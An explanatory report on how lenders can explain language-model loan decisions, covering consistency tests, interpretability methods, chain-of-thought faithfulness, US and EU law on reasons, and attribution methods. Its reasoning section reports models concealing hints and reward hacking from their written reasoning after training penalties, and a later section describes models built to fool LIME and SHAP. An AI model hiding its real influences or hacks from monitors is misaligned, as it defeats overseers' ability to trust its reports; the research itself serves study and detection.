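The systems in Priest's tests were not deciding at random, because adding a documented bank error and a loss to a complaint, or recasting the problem as the writer's own mistake, changed their decisions far more than style did. Two other language models checked a sample of the rewrites for changed facts. One flagged material changes in 3.3% of the sample and the other in 11.7%, but excluding the flagged rewrites barely reduced GPT-4o-mini's flip rate. When Priest reran identical texts on another day at temperature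 zero, GPT-4o-mini put 2.8% of them in a different category, so some of the apparent sensitivity to style may be ordinary variation between runs.

Priest then tried to fix the problem by having a model first rewrite every complaint in one plain style. This cut GPT-4o-mini's average gaps between education levels and between social classes by about 90%, but Priest could not establish that it made individual decisions steadier. A majority vote over three standard styles lowered the flip rate only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A bank that measured only the gaps between groups would have considered the fix a success.

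Testing a model only by repeating identical cases can miss how much its answers change when an irrelevant detail changes. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients, using real hospital records with invented names. Gemini-3-Flash changed its rating in about 0.4% of identical repeats, but in 11.7% of cases when the researchers swapped the patient's name and gender. The swap changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of ratings, depending on the model. The researchers left out conditions specific to one sex, but gender can still be medically relevant, so not all of these changes are mistakes.

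### Consistent errors

Consistency does not show that a decision is right. If an applicant's file contains someone else's arrears, the model may recommend refusal in every run, however the prompt is worded, because the error is in the file each time.

A model can also be consistently unfair. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on real mortgage applications at temperature zero. Each application appeared twice with the same finances, once with its original neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to minorities, and once with a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two versions differed only in the neighbourhood's minority share and its relative income, which the researchers matched closely. In New York, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the applications from mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same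 applications when the neighbourhood was mostly White. Repeating either version alone would have revealed little or nothing of this gap. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gaps.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a similar problem in models that compare two answers and pick the better one. On one set of questions, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.979 for agreement with itself on repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the model changed its verdict on 37% of the questions.

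*ALLMTS* (2026), a study of medical triage, ran 50 patient cases ten times each. One method had a model read the relevant medical guideline before rating the patient's urgency. Its ratings were right in all ten runs for 43 cases and wrong in all ten for one. If the wrong rating was the same each time, counting how often the rating changed between runs would give zero for that case, just as it would for the 43 correct ones.

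## What a language model's internals and written reasoning reveal

Researchers look for the reason "decline" scored highest in the numbers inside the model and in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Each can explain some behaviour, and researchers have measured some of what each leaves out.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Much of a language model's arithmetic takes place in neurons, small units that each combine their inputs into one number, called an activation. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, so for years the natural way to interpret a model, finding out what makes each neuron active, looked hopeless. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so must spread each concept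 over several of them.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three facts about a loan applicant. The numbers are invented.

| Fact | Effect on neuron 1 | Effect on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears | 1 | 0 |
| High income | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Poor spelling | −0.5 | −0.87 |

For an applicant with arrears and a high income, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. An analyst who looked only at neuron 1 couldn't tell which facts produced the 0.5, since all three affect it.

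A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that researchers train to undo this mixing:

1. They run a large amount of text through the language model and record the activations $x$ at one point in it.
2. The autoencoder turns each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers $f_i$, called features. None can be negative, and most are zero.
3. It rebuilds the activations from the features alone, which gives an approximation $\hat{x}$.
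4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this total as small as possible:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activations. The second part grows as features become more active, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In the example, features of 1 for arrears, 1 for high income and 0 for poor spelling rebuild the activations exactly. So do 2, 2 and 1, because the three rows of the table sum to zero and adding 1 to every feature therefore changes nothing. The second part favours the first set of features, which adds up to 2 instead of 5.

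The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or another language model reads the passages that activate a feature and proposes a label, which can be wrong.

### How an attribution graph links features

A list of active features shows what the model has picked up from a prompt, but not how it used that information. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing this in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method replaces the autoencoder with a related model called a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a layer's neurons from their input, so its features can stand in for the neurons in the calculation. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about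 235 were active on an average token.

For each prompt, the researchers record the active features and work out how strongly each one raises or lowers those that come later. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

A feature with activation 2 and a connection of weight 0.5 therefore contributes 1. The researchers can add up the contributions because they hold fixed the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens the model draws information from. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram in which arrows run from the tokens of the prompt, through features, to the possible next tokens. Methods that score only the inputs, such as Shapley values, leave out these intermediate steps.

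Where the features don't reproduce the original activations, the researchers add an "error node" containing the difference. This makes the totals correct, but nobody can interpret the node. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program discards the weaker ones. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. People then group similar features under one label.

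Researchers can mislabel a model's features even in arithmetic, where the right answer is known. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature that detects a 6 being added to a 9 for one that detects sums ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be worse with fuzzier subjects.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then its capital.

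In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to "Austin".

Because the graph describes the transcoder's version of the calculation, it is only a hypothesis about the real model. The researchers tested it by changing activations in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

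The last test is the most convincing because it changed only an intermediate step and the answer changed as predicted. An analyst could run a similar test on the loan file. Removing the applicant's letter removes its facts, tone and spelling mistakes all at once. If the analyst could find the model's features for spelling mistakes, suppressing only those features would test the effect of the spelling separately.

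### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms the model uses. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), and a loan file with bank statements runs to thousands of words.

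In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues ran a small 18-layer model with features in place of its neurons and no error nodes to correct the result. This replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with high confidence, so the match on ordinary text would probably be better. But a replacement model that misses half of the tested tokens can't fully account for the original.

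The more important limitation for lending is that the graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A choice between "approve", "decline" and "refer" has the same form, so a graph could trace "decline" to the word in the list of options and miss the reason for choosing it. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of features as well.

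Unusual inputs are also hard to trace. When the researchers sent a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitalization, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. This is a weakness in a tool for investigating odd decisions, because those decisions often start with unusual inputs.

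A plausible explanation may also be spurious. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to human emotions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar results in AI research, where sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every explanation against a specific alternative. A validator could therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and check whether it produces an equally plausible explanation. The Dallas result has stronger support than a plausible label because the researchers predicted the effects of their changes and then observed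 them.

### The return to individual neurons

Researchers turned to autoencoders and transcoders because neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this belief was largely mistaken. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it.

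The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

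Part of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, and part comes from how analysts define a single job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the first and last examples would call them unrelated. Cammarata counts them as one job because each grew out of the one before, and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how jobs are counted and on how many weak activations the analyst includes.

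*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection is clear from the neuron's effect, which is to add "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

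*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons are good enough to predict which text activates them. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Telling them from closely related text would be harder. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the model studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, raised its log loss by only 2.9%. The model's output on any one token therefore depends mostly on a small share of its neurons.

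That share is still a large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

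The 2026 work makes the old claim that neurons are hopeless very hard to defend, but it does not show that neurons are better units than features. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two in 2025 and found features clearly ahead on their own measures, and the newer studies use different tests. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished models, although much of the work probably carries over.

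### From readable parts to an explained decision

Even if every neuron had a clear label, a loan decision would still not have an explanation that anyone could use. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the strongest 7.8% of activations came to 320 neurons per layer for each token. At that rate, a 40-layer model would have 12,800 such neurons per token and about 26 million activations over a 2,000-token file, compared with four lines in the scorecard's explanation.

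Someone has to choose which of those neurons to mention. The theorem on complete explanations suggests that a summary short enough to read will leave a lot out, so an analyst needs to check whether it omits anything that changed the decision. The labels alone aren't enough to determine this, because one neuron can cancel another or matter only when a third is active. The analyst has to change activations and see whether the recommendation changes.

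The 2.9% rise in loss also doesn't show that the weaker neurons can be ignored, because it is an average over a lot of text. Most words are easy to predict, and a model could still predict them accurately even if removing those neurons changed a few close decisions from "approve" to "decline". An analyst who wanted to ignore the weaker neurons would first have to check that the loan recommendations stayed the same without them.

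Readable neurons make it easier to look for a particular problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose.

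### When written reasoning leaves out the cause

Reading a model's written reasoning takes minutes and needs no access to its parameters, but the text can differ from the actual calculation. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. It had probably learned to explain addition from what people write about it, separately from learning to add.

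That explanation came after the answer. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be faithful, because the model computes its answer partly from that text. But the reasoning may still start from the conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it could not easily calculate, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get this figure. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model reached the correct result whatever the user suggested.

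In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, another team at Anthropic measured how often this kind of influence goes unmentioned. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options. The hints included a remark that a professor favoured that option, an answer left in the question's metadata, and a message offering the answer through unauthorised access to a system. When the model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. They also corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

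Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint involved unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Both models' reasoning was less faithful on harder questions. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a hint always pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose the wrong answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings their reasoning mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

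These rates were measured on models from early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to newer ones without a new test. Written reasoning may also reveal other kinds of influence more often than these rates suggest. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation unless it records the steps. The more a model can do without writing, the less this helps, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

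### Penalising what the reasoning shows

If a model's reasoning mentions an improper shortcut, the obvious remedy is to penalise it in training. Google saw the effect of doing this in a small run where a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. No production model came out of the run.

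According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), hacking vocabulary became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

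If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. By this rough calculation, the number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a modest decline in hacking, although it had risen by about a quarter.

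Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution would apply to a lender that trained a model never to mention an applicant's neighbourhood, because the model might stop mentioning the neighbourhood but still use it in its decisions.

Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning on request. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of brief posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, because the test did not yet exist. If a model scores high, reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that the model has nothing to hide, though the score doesn't show that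 it is hiding anything.

### What a validator can cite

The strongest evidence from a model's internals comes from changing them and observing the effect. Suppose a validator suppresses the neurons that respond to spelling mistakes while the model processes 200 loan files, and the recommendation changes in 12. If suppressing the same number of unrelated neurons changes none, the validator can report that spelling affected those 12 recommendations. If no recommendation had changed when the spelling neurons were suppressed, the validator could report only that suppressing them had no effect, since other neurons might carry the same information.

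This kind of test requires access to the model's parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs for popular open models, but a bank that rents a closed model would have to rely on the vendor to run the analysis.

A bank can run its own version of the hint experiment if the vendor supplies the model's full written reasoning, not a summary. The validator might add a sentence to each loan file stating that a branch manager expects the loan to be approved, and keep the files in which this changes the recommendation. If the reasoning mentions the manager in all of 300 such files, the validator can be about 95% confident that the model omits this influence less than 1% of the time in similar files. This result would not cover influences the validator did not test, such as the applicant's spelling, and the validator would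 need to repeat the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

Both kinds of result belong in a validation file as evidence about a specific behaviour, together with the model version, the files tested and the number of failures. They can give a bank good grounds to reject a model, because one improper influence may be enough. But passing any number of these tests doesn't show that the model's reasons are sound in general, since each test covers only the influence that someone chose to look for.

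## Decisions for which the law still requires reasons

A bank that refuses someone a loan is often legally required to give that person reasons, and showing that its model passed every test doesn't meet this requirement. U.S. and EU law require much less than a full account of the model, but the reasons the bank gives must be true.

### Refusal notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A bank may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. It can put the reasons in the refusal notice. Alternatively, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains, it can tell applicants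 that they have 60 days to ask for the reasons, then answer any request within 30 days.

The official interpretation of the regulation requires little detail. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short, and the bank need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The interpretation also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. For the applicant who scored 50 on the scorecard, "accounts in arrears" and "debt payments as a share of income" would probably be enough, with no mention of points or the cut-off. But the reasons must be factors that the bank actually considered or scored, and it can't leave out a principal reason just because the applicant would find it strange. A bank can't tell whether a language model's own list of reasons meets this requirement.

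The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, applied it to AI in two circulars. In the first, 2022-03, it told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). It added in a footnote that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), it said that lenders could not tick the nearest item on the sample forms' checklist of common reasons if that item was too vague or missed the real reason. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law.

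Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The bureau said it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and made compliance less burdensome, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn in April 2026. The bureau did not dispute the conclusions of any withdrawn document in the notice, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC)'s *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau did object in general terms that many of the documents went beyond the statutes.

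The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it survived the withdrawal, and applicants can still sue under the Act. The CFPB amended Regulation B, effective July 2026, but none of the three major changes listed in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concerns the statement of reasons. Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the bureau restated the duty in May 2026 in a new circular, Circular 2026-03. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page doesn't list it, though the page may leave out circulars. Liput's description also closely matches the 2022 circular.

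CFPB examiners found that some car lenders had never checked whether their process for selecting reasons produced accurate ones, according to Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month*.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain personal details "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that, to check the result, she needed the formula, her value for each factor and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule.

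In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles a person subject to an automated decision to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, but a company cannot refuse to explain because its calculation is complicated. The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

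A bank that gave an applicant its model's parameters would therefore fail this test, even though the parameters are a completely faithful explanation in Suzuki and Wang's sense. A readable explanation that did not match the calculation would also fail, because it would not describe what was "actually applied".

Trade secrets don't remove the right either. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The judges ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a business secret.

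This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA extended the right to a credit score on which a third party "draws strongly" when deciding whether to offer a contract. The right may not apply if a bank underwriter really makes their own decision.

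Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person bases on a model's output. The model's use must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Someone who considers that the decision has seriously harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the model's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might answer that the model recommended refusal, that an underwriter agreed, and that both relied on the arrears. The bank would not have to describe how the model works, but it would have to know that both had in fact relied on the arrears. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

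Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A bank could reply that a right tied to high-risk systems makes little sense before the rules for those systems take effect.

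### How lenders calculate reasons

A bank that uses a scorecard can find the reasons for its decision in the points the applicant received on each factor. The official interpretation of Regulation B accepts two ways of doing this. The bank can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

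Giving reasons becomes harder when the effect of one fact depends on another. Suppose a model starts every applicant at 80 points and approves anyone who ends with at least 55. It subtracts 20 points for arrears, 10 for low income and 5 for high debt, and another 15 if low income and high debt occur together. An applicant with all three problems scores 30. A real model would not be this simple to describe.

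Shapley values divide the 50 lost points among the three facts. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort among its participants. The bank starts from a reference applicant with none of the problems, switches to the real applicant's facts one at a time, and records how many points each switch removes. The order matters because the extra 15 points are counted against income or debt, whichever is switched second. A fact's Shapley value is the average number of points it removes over all possible orders.

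| Order of switching | Arrears | Low income | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears, income, debt | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Arrears, debt, income | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Income, arrears, debt | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Income, debt, arrears | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Debt, arrears, income | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Debt, income, arrears | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| **Average** | **20** | **17.5** | **12.5** |

In general, if $N$ is the set of all $n$ facts and $v(S)$ is the score when the facts in $S$ are the applicant's and the rest are the reference applicant's, the Shapley value of fact $i$ is

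$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $i$. Lost points appear as negative values. The number of sets doubles with each extra fact, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. With a higher income, this applicant would have scored 55 and received the loan. Clearing the arrears would have raised the score only to 50, so an applicant who paid them off and reapplied would still be refused, even though arrears rank first by Shapley value. Both explanations are correct answers to different questions. The American requirement to give principal reasons fits the Shapley values better, while the European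 judges' suggestion describes a counterfactual.

Another common method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe how the model behaves only for files similar to this applicant's, and they can change from run to run because LIME alters the copies at random.

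### How far these reasons can be trusted

Shapley values depend on the choice of reference applicant. If the bank instead compares the applicant with someone who also has high debt, the reference score is 75 and debt explains none of the difference. Low income then lowers the score by 25 points, and arrears lower it by 20. The main reason for the refusal changes from arrears to income, although the model, applicant and method are the same. American law seems to allow this, since the official interpretation lets banks with scorecards choose between two reference groups.

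Different methods also give conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods, including LIME and a version of Shapley values, on four datasets. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, or in what order. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had run into such conflicts at work, and there was no accepted way to settle them.

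How an explanation is produced matters more when the person giving it has something to gain from it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that a lender and a refused applicant have opposing interests, and that the lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. The lender can try several combinations and send the most convenient result. The applicant has no correct explanation to compare it with. An examiner with access to the model could repeat the calculation, but might learn more by testing the model directly.

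A lender could also build a model that deceives the explanation method. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, shows how. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Both LIME and SHAP query the model with altered files, many of which look unlike any real applicant's. In one experiment, on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, the researchers built a model that decided by gender when a file looked real and by a harmless feature when it looked artificial. The explanations tended to point to the harmless feature, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. Because this takes deliberate fraud, it is a bigger concern for an examiner than for a bank checking its own model.

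Counterfactuals have similar weaknesses. Slack and colleagues (2021) trained models for which a slight adjustment to a person's data led the search to a very different counterfactual. For some groups, that adjustment made the change needed for approval up to 20 times smaller, while the models looked fair to an auditor who used the original data. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that LIME and SHAP explanations could shift considerably after changes to the input that barely affected the prediction.

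Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods, such as Shapley values, that meet two conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, and the contributions for the sum of two models must equal the sum of the contributions for each. For a flexible enough class of models, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing on some simple questions about how the model responds to small changes in its inputs.

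Suppose a model whose only input is income scores an applicant with $60,000 ten points above a reference applicant with $30,000. An explanation that divides this difference among the inputs must attribute all ten points to income. Above $60,000, one such model might keep raising the score while another starts lowering it. The explanation is identical for both, so the applicant can't learn from it whether earning slightly more would help.

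The theorem concerns how a model's output would change if a feature changed, so it doesn't rule out using Shapley values to find principal reasons. It is also a worst-case result that doesn't apply to a simple scorecard. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that rerunning the model with the feature changed can predict the effect of such a change better than many attribution methods. A bank that wants to tell applicants that a higher income would have got them the loan should therefore first rerun the model with the higher income.

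### Free text

All of these methods work best on a table with fixed columns. A bank can replace an applicant's income with a typical income, but there is no typical word to replace each word of a letter. Deleting words can reverse the meaning, as when "no missed payments" becomes "missed payments". And if both the letter and a bank statement mention the arrears, deleting either mention alone may change nothing, so a method that deletes one passage at a time would give the arrears no weight. The Shapley calculation also includes versions with both mentions deleted, but it splits the effect between the two mentions, so a principal reason can look like two minor ones.

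The law also requires reasons, and a list of scores for 2,000 tokens does not contain any. An analyst can group the tokens, for example by dividing the file into ten passages and running the model on all 1,024 combinations of them, several times each if the answers vary. This might show that the applicant's letter lowered the chance of approval, but citing the letter as a whole hardly gives the applicant a specific reason.

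Counterfactuals for text are easy to find but hard to use, because a letter can be reworded in countless ways and the smallest edit that reverses the decision may be trivial, such as a corrected spelling. A validator would want to know about such an edit, because it would be a good reason to stop using the model for loans. If spelling was a principal reason for a refusal, Regulation B would require the bank to tell the applicant.

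### Letting the model read and a rule decide

A common way around these problems is to use the language model only to extract facts and leave the decision to a scorecard or another simple rule:

1. The bank draws up a list of fields, such as the number of accounts in arrears, and defines each one.
2. The language model fills in the fields from the file and copies out the passage it used for each, or records that it found nothing.
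3. Ordinary software checks that every copied passage really appears in the file and that the figures add up.
4. The scorecard turns the fields into points and makes the decision.
5. The bank takes the reasons for its notice from the points.

The last two steps have the advantages that Rudin claims for simple models. The extraction remains opaque, but a person can look up the correct number of accounts in arrears, so the bank can measure how often the model gets it wrong. The bank can also reword files, as Priest did, and check whether the extracted fields stay the same.

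If the model fills in each of ten fields correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about one file in ten will contain a mistake. Many of these mistakes won't change the decision, but on the scorecard used earlier, an applicant would lose 45 points if the model invented two accounts in arrears. The copied passages make wrong entries easier to find. They help less with omissions, because when the model overlooks a fact there is no passage to check, so someone has to read the file.

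An applicant is more likely to catch such mistakes than if the language model decided alone. Suppose the model counts arrears that belong to the applicant's former partner. A notice that gives "accounts in arrears" as a reason correctly reports what the scorecard used, and the applicant can see that the arrears are not theirs and dispute them. In the EU, the applicant could also ask to see the extracted fields, because the GDPR separately entitles people to check that their personal data are correct, as the Court of Justice of the European Union has noted. The Court counted data that a company generates itself as personal data.

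The arrangement works only while the fields record facts. If a yes-or-no field for whether the explanation for the arrears is credible carries 40 points, the language model is in effect making the decision again. The notice would accurately reflect the scorecard by giving "explanation not credible" as a reason, but nobody at the bank could tell the applicant what was wrong with the explanation.

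## What financial supervisors accept in place of full explanation

A bank whose model misjudges risk can lose its depositors' money, even if it sends every refused applicant an accurate notice. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks and insurers, therefore generally expect firms to be able to explain the models behind important decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey in which firms raised explainability with supervisors more often than any other AI issue.

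Some supervisors accept less than a full explanation if the firm adds other safeguards. Pérez-Cruz and three colleagues propose a waiver that would make this arrangement explicit. Their paper gives their own views, not those of the Bank for International Settlements, so it binds no bank or supervisor.

### The explainability waiver

To use a complex model that it could not fully explain, a bank would have to do five things:

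1. Rate each use of a model by risk and set a standard of explanation to match. The standard is higher where customers or regulators are likely to want reasons, or where errors would be costly.
2. Justify the choice of a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones, called challengers.
3. Show that the complex model performs "unambiguously and significantly better".
4. Show that the model falls only a little short of the standard of explanation, taking into account how risky the use is.
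5. Add safeguards, such as frequent testing and human oversight.

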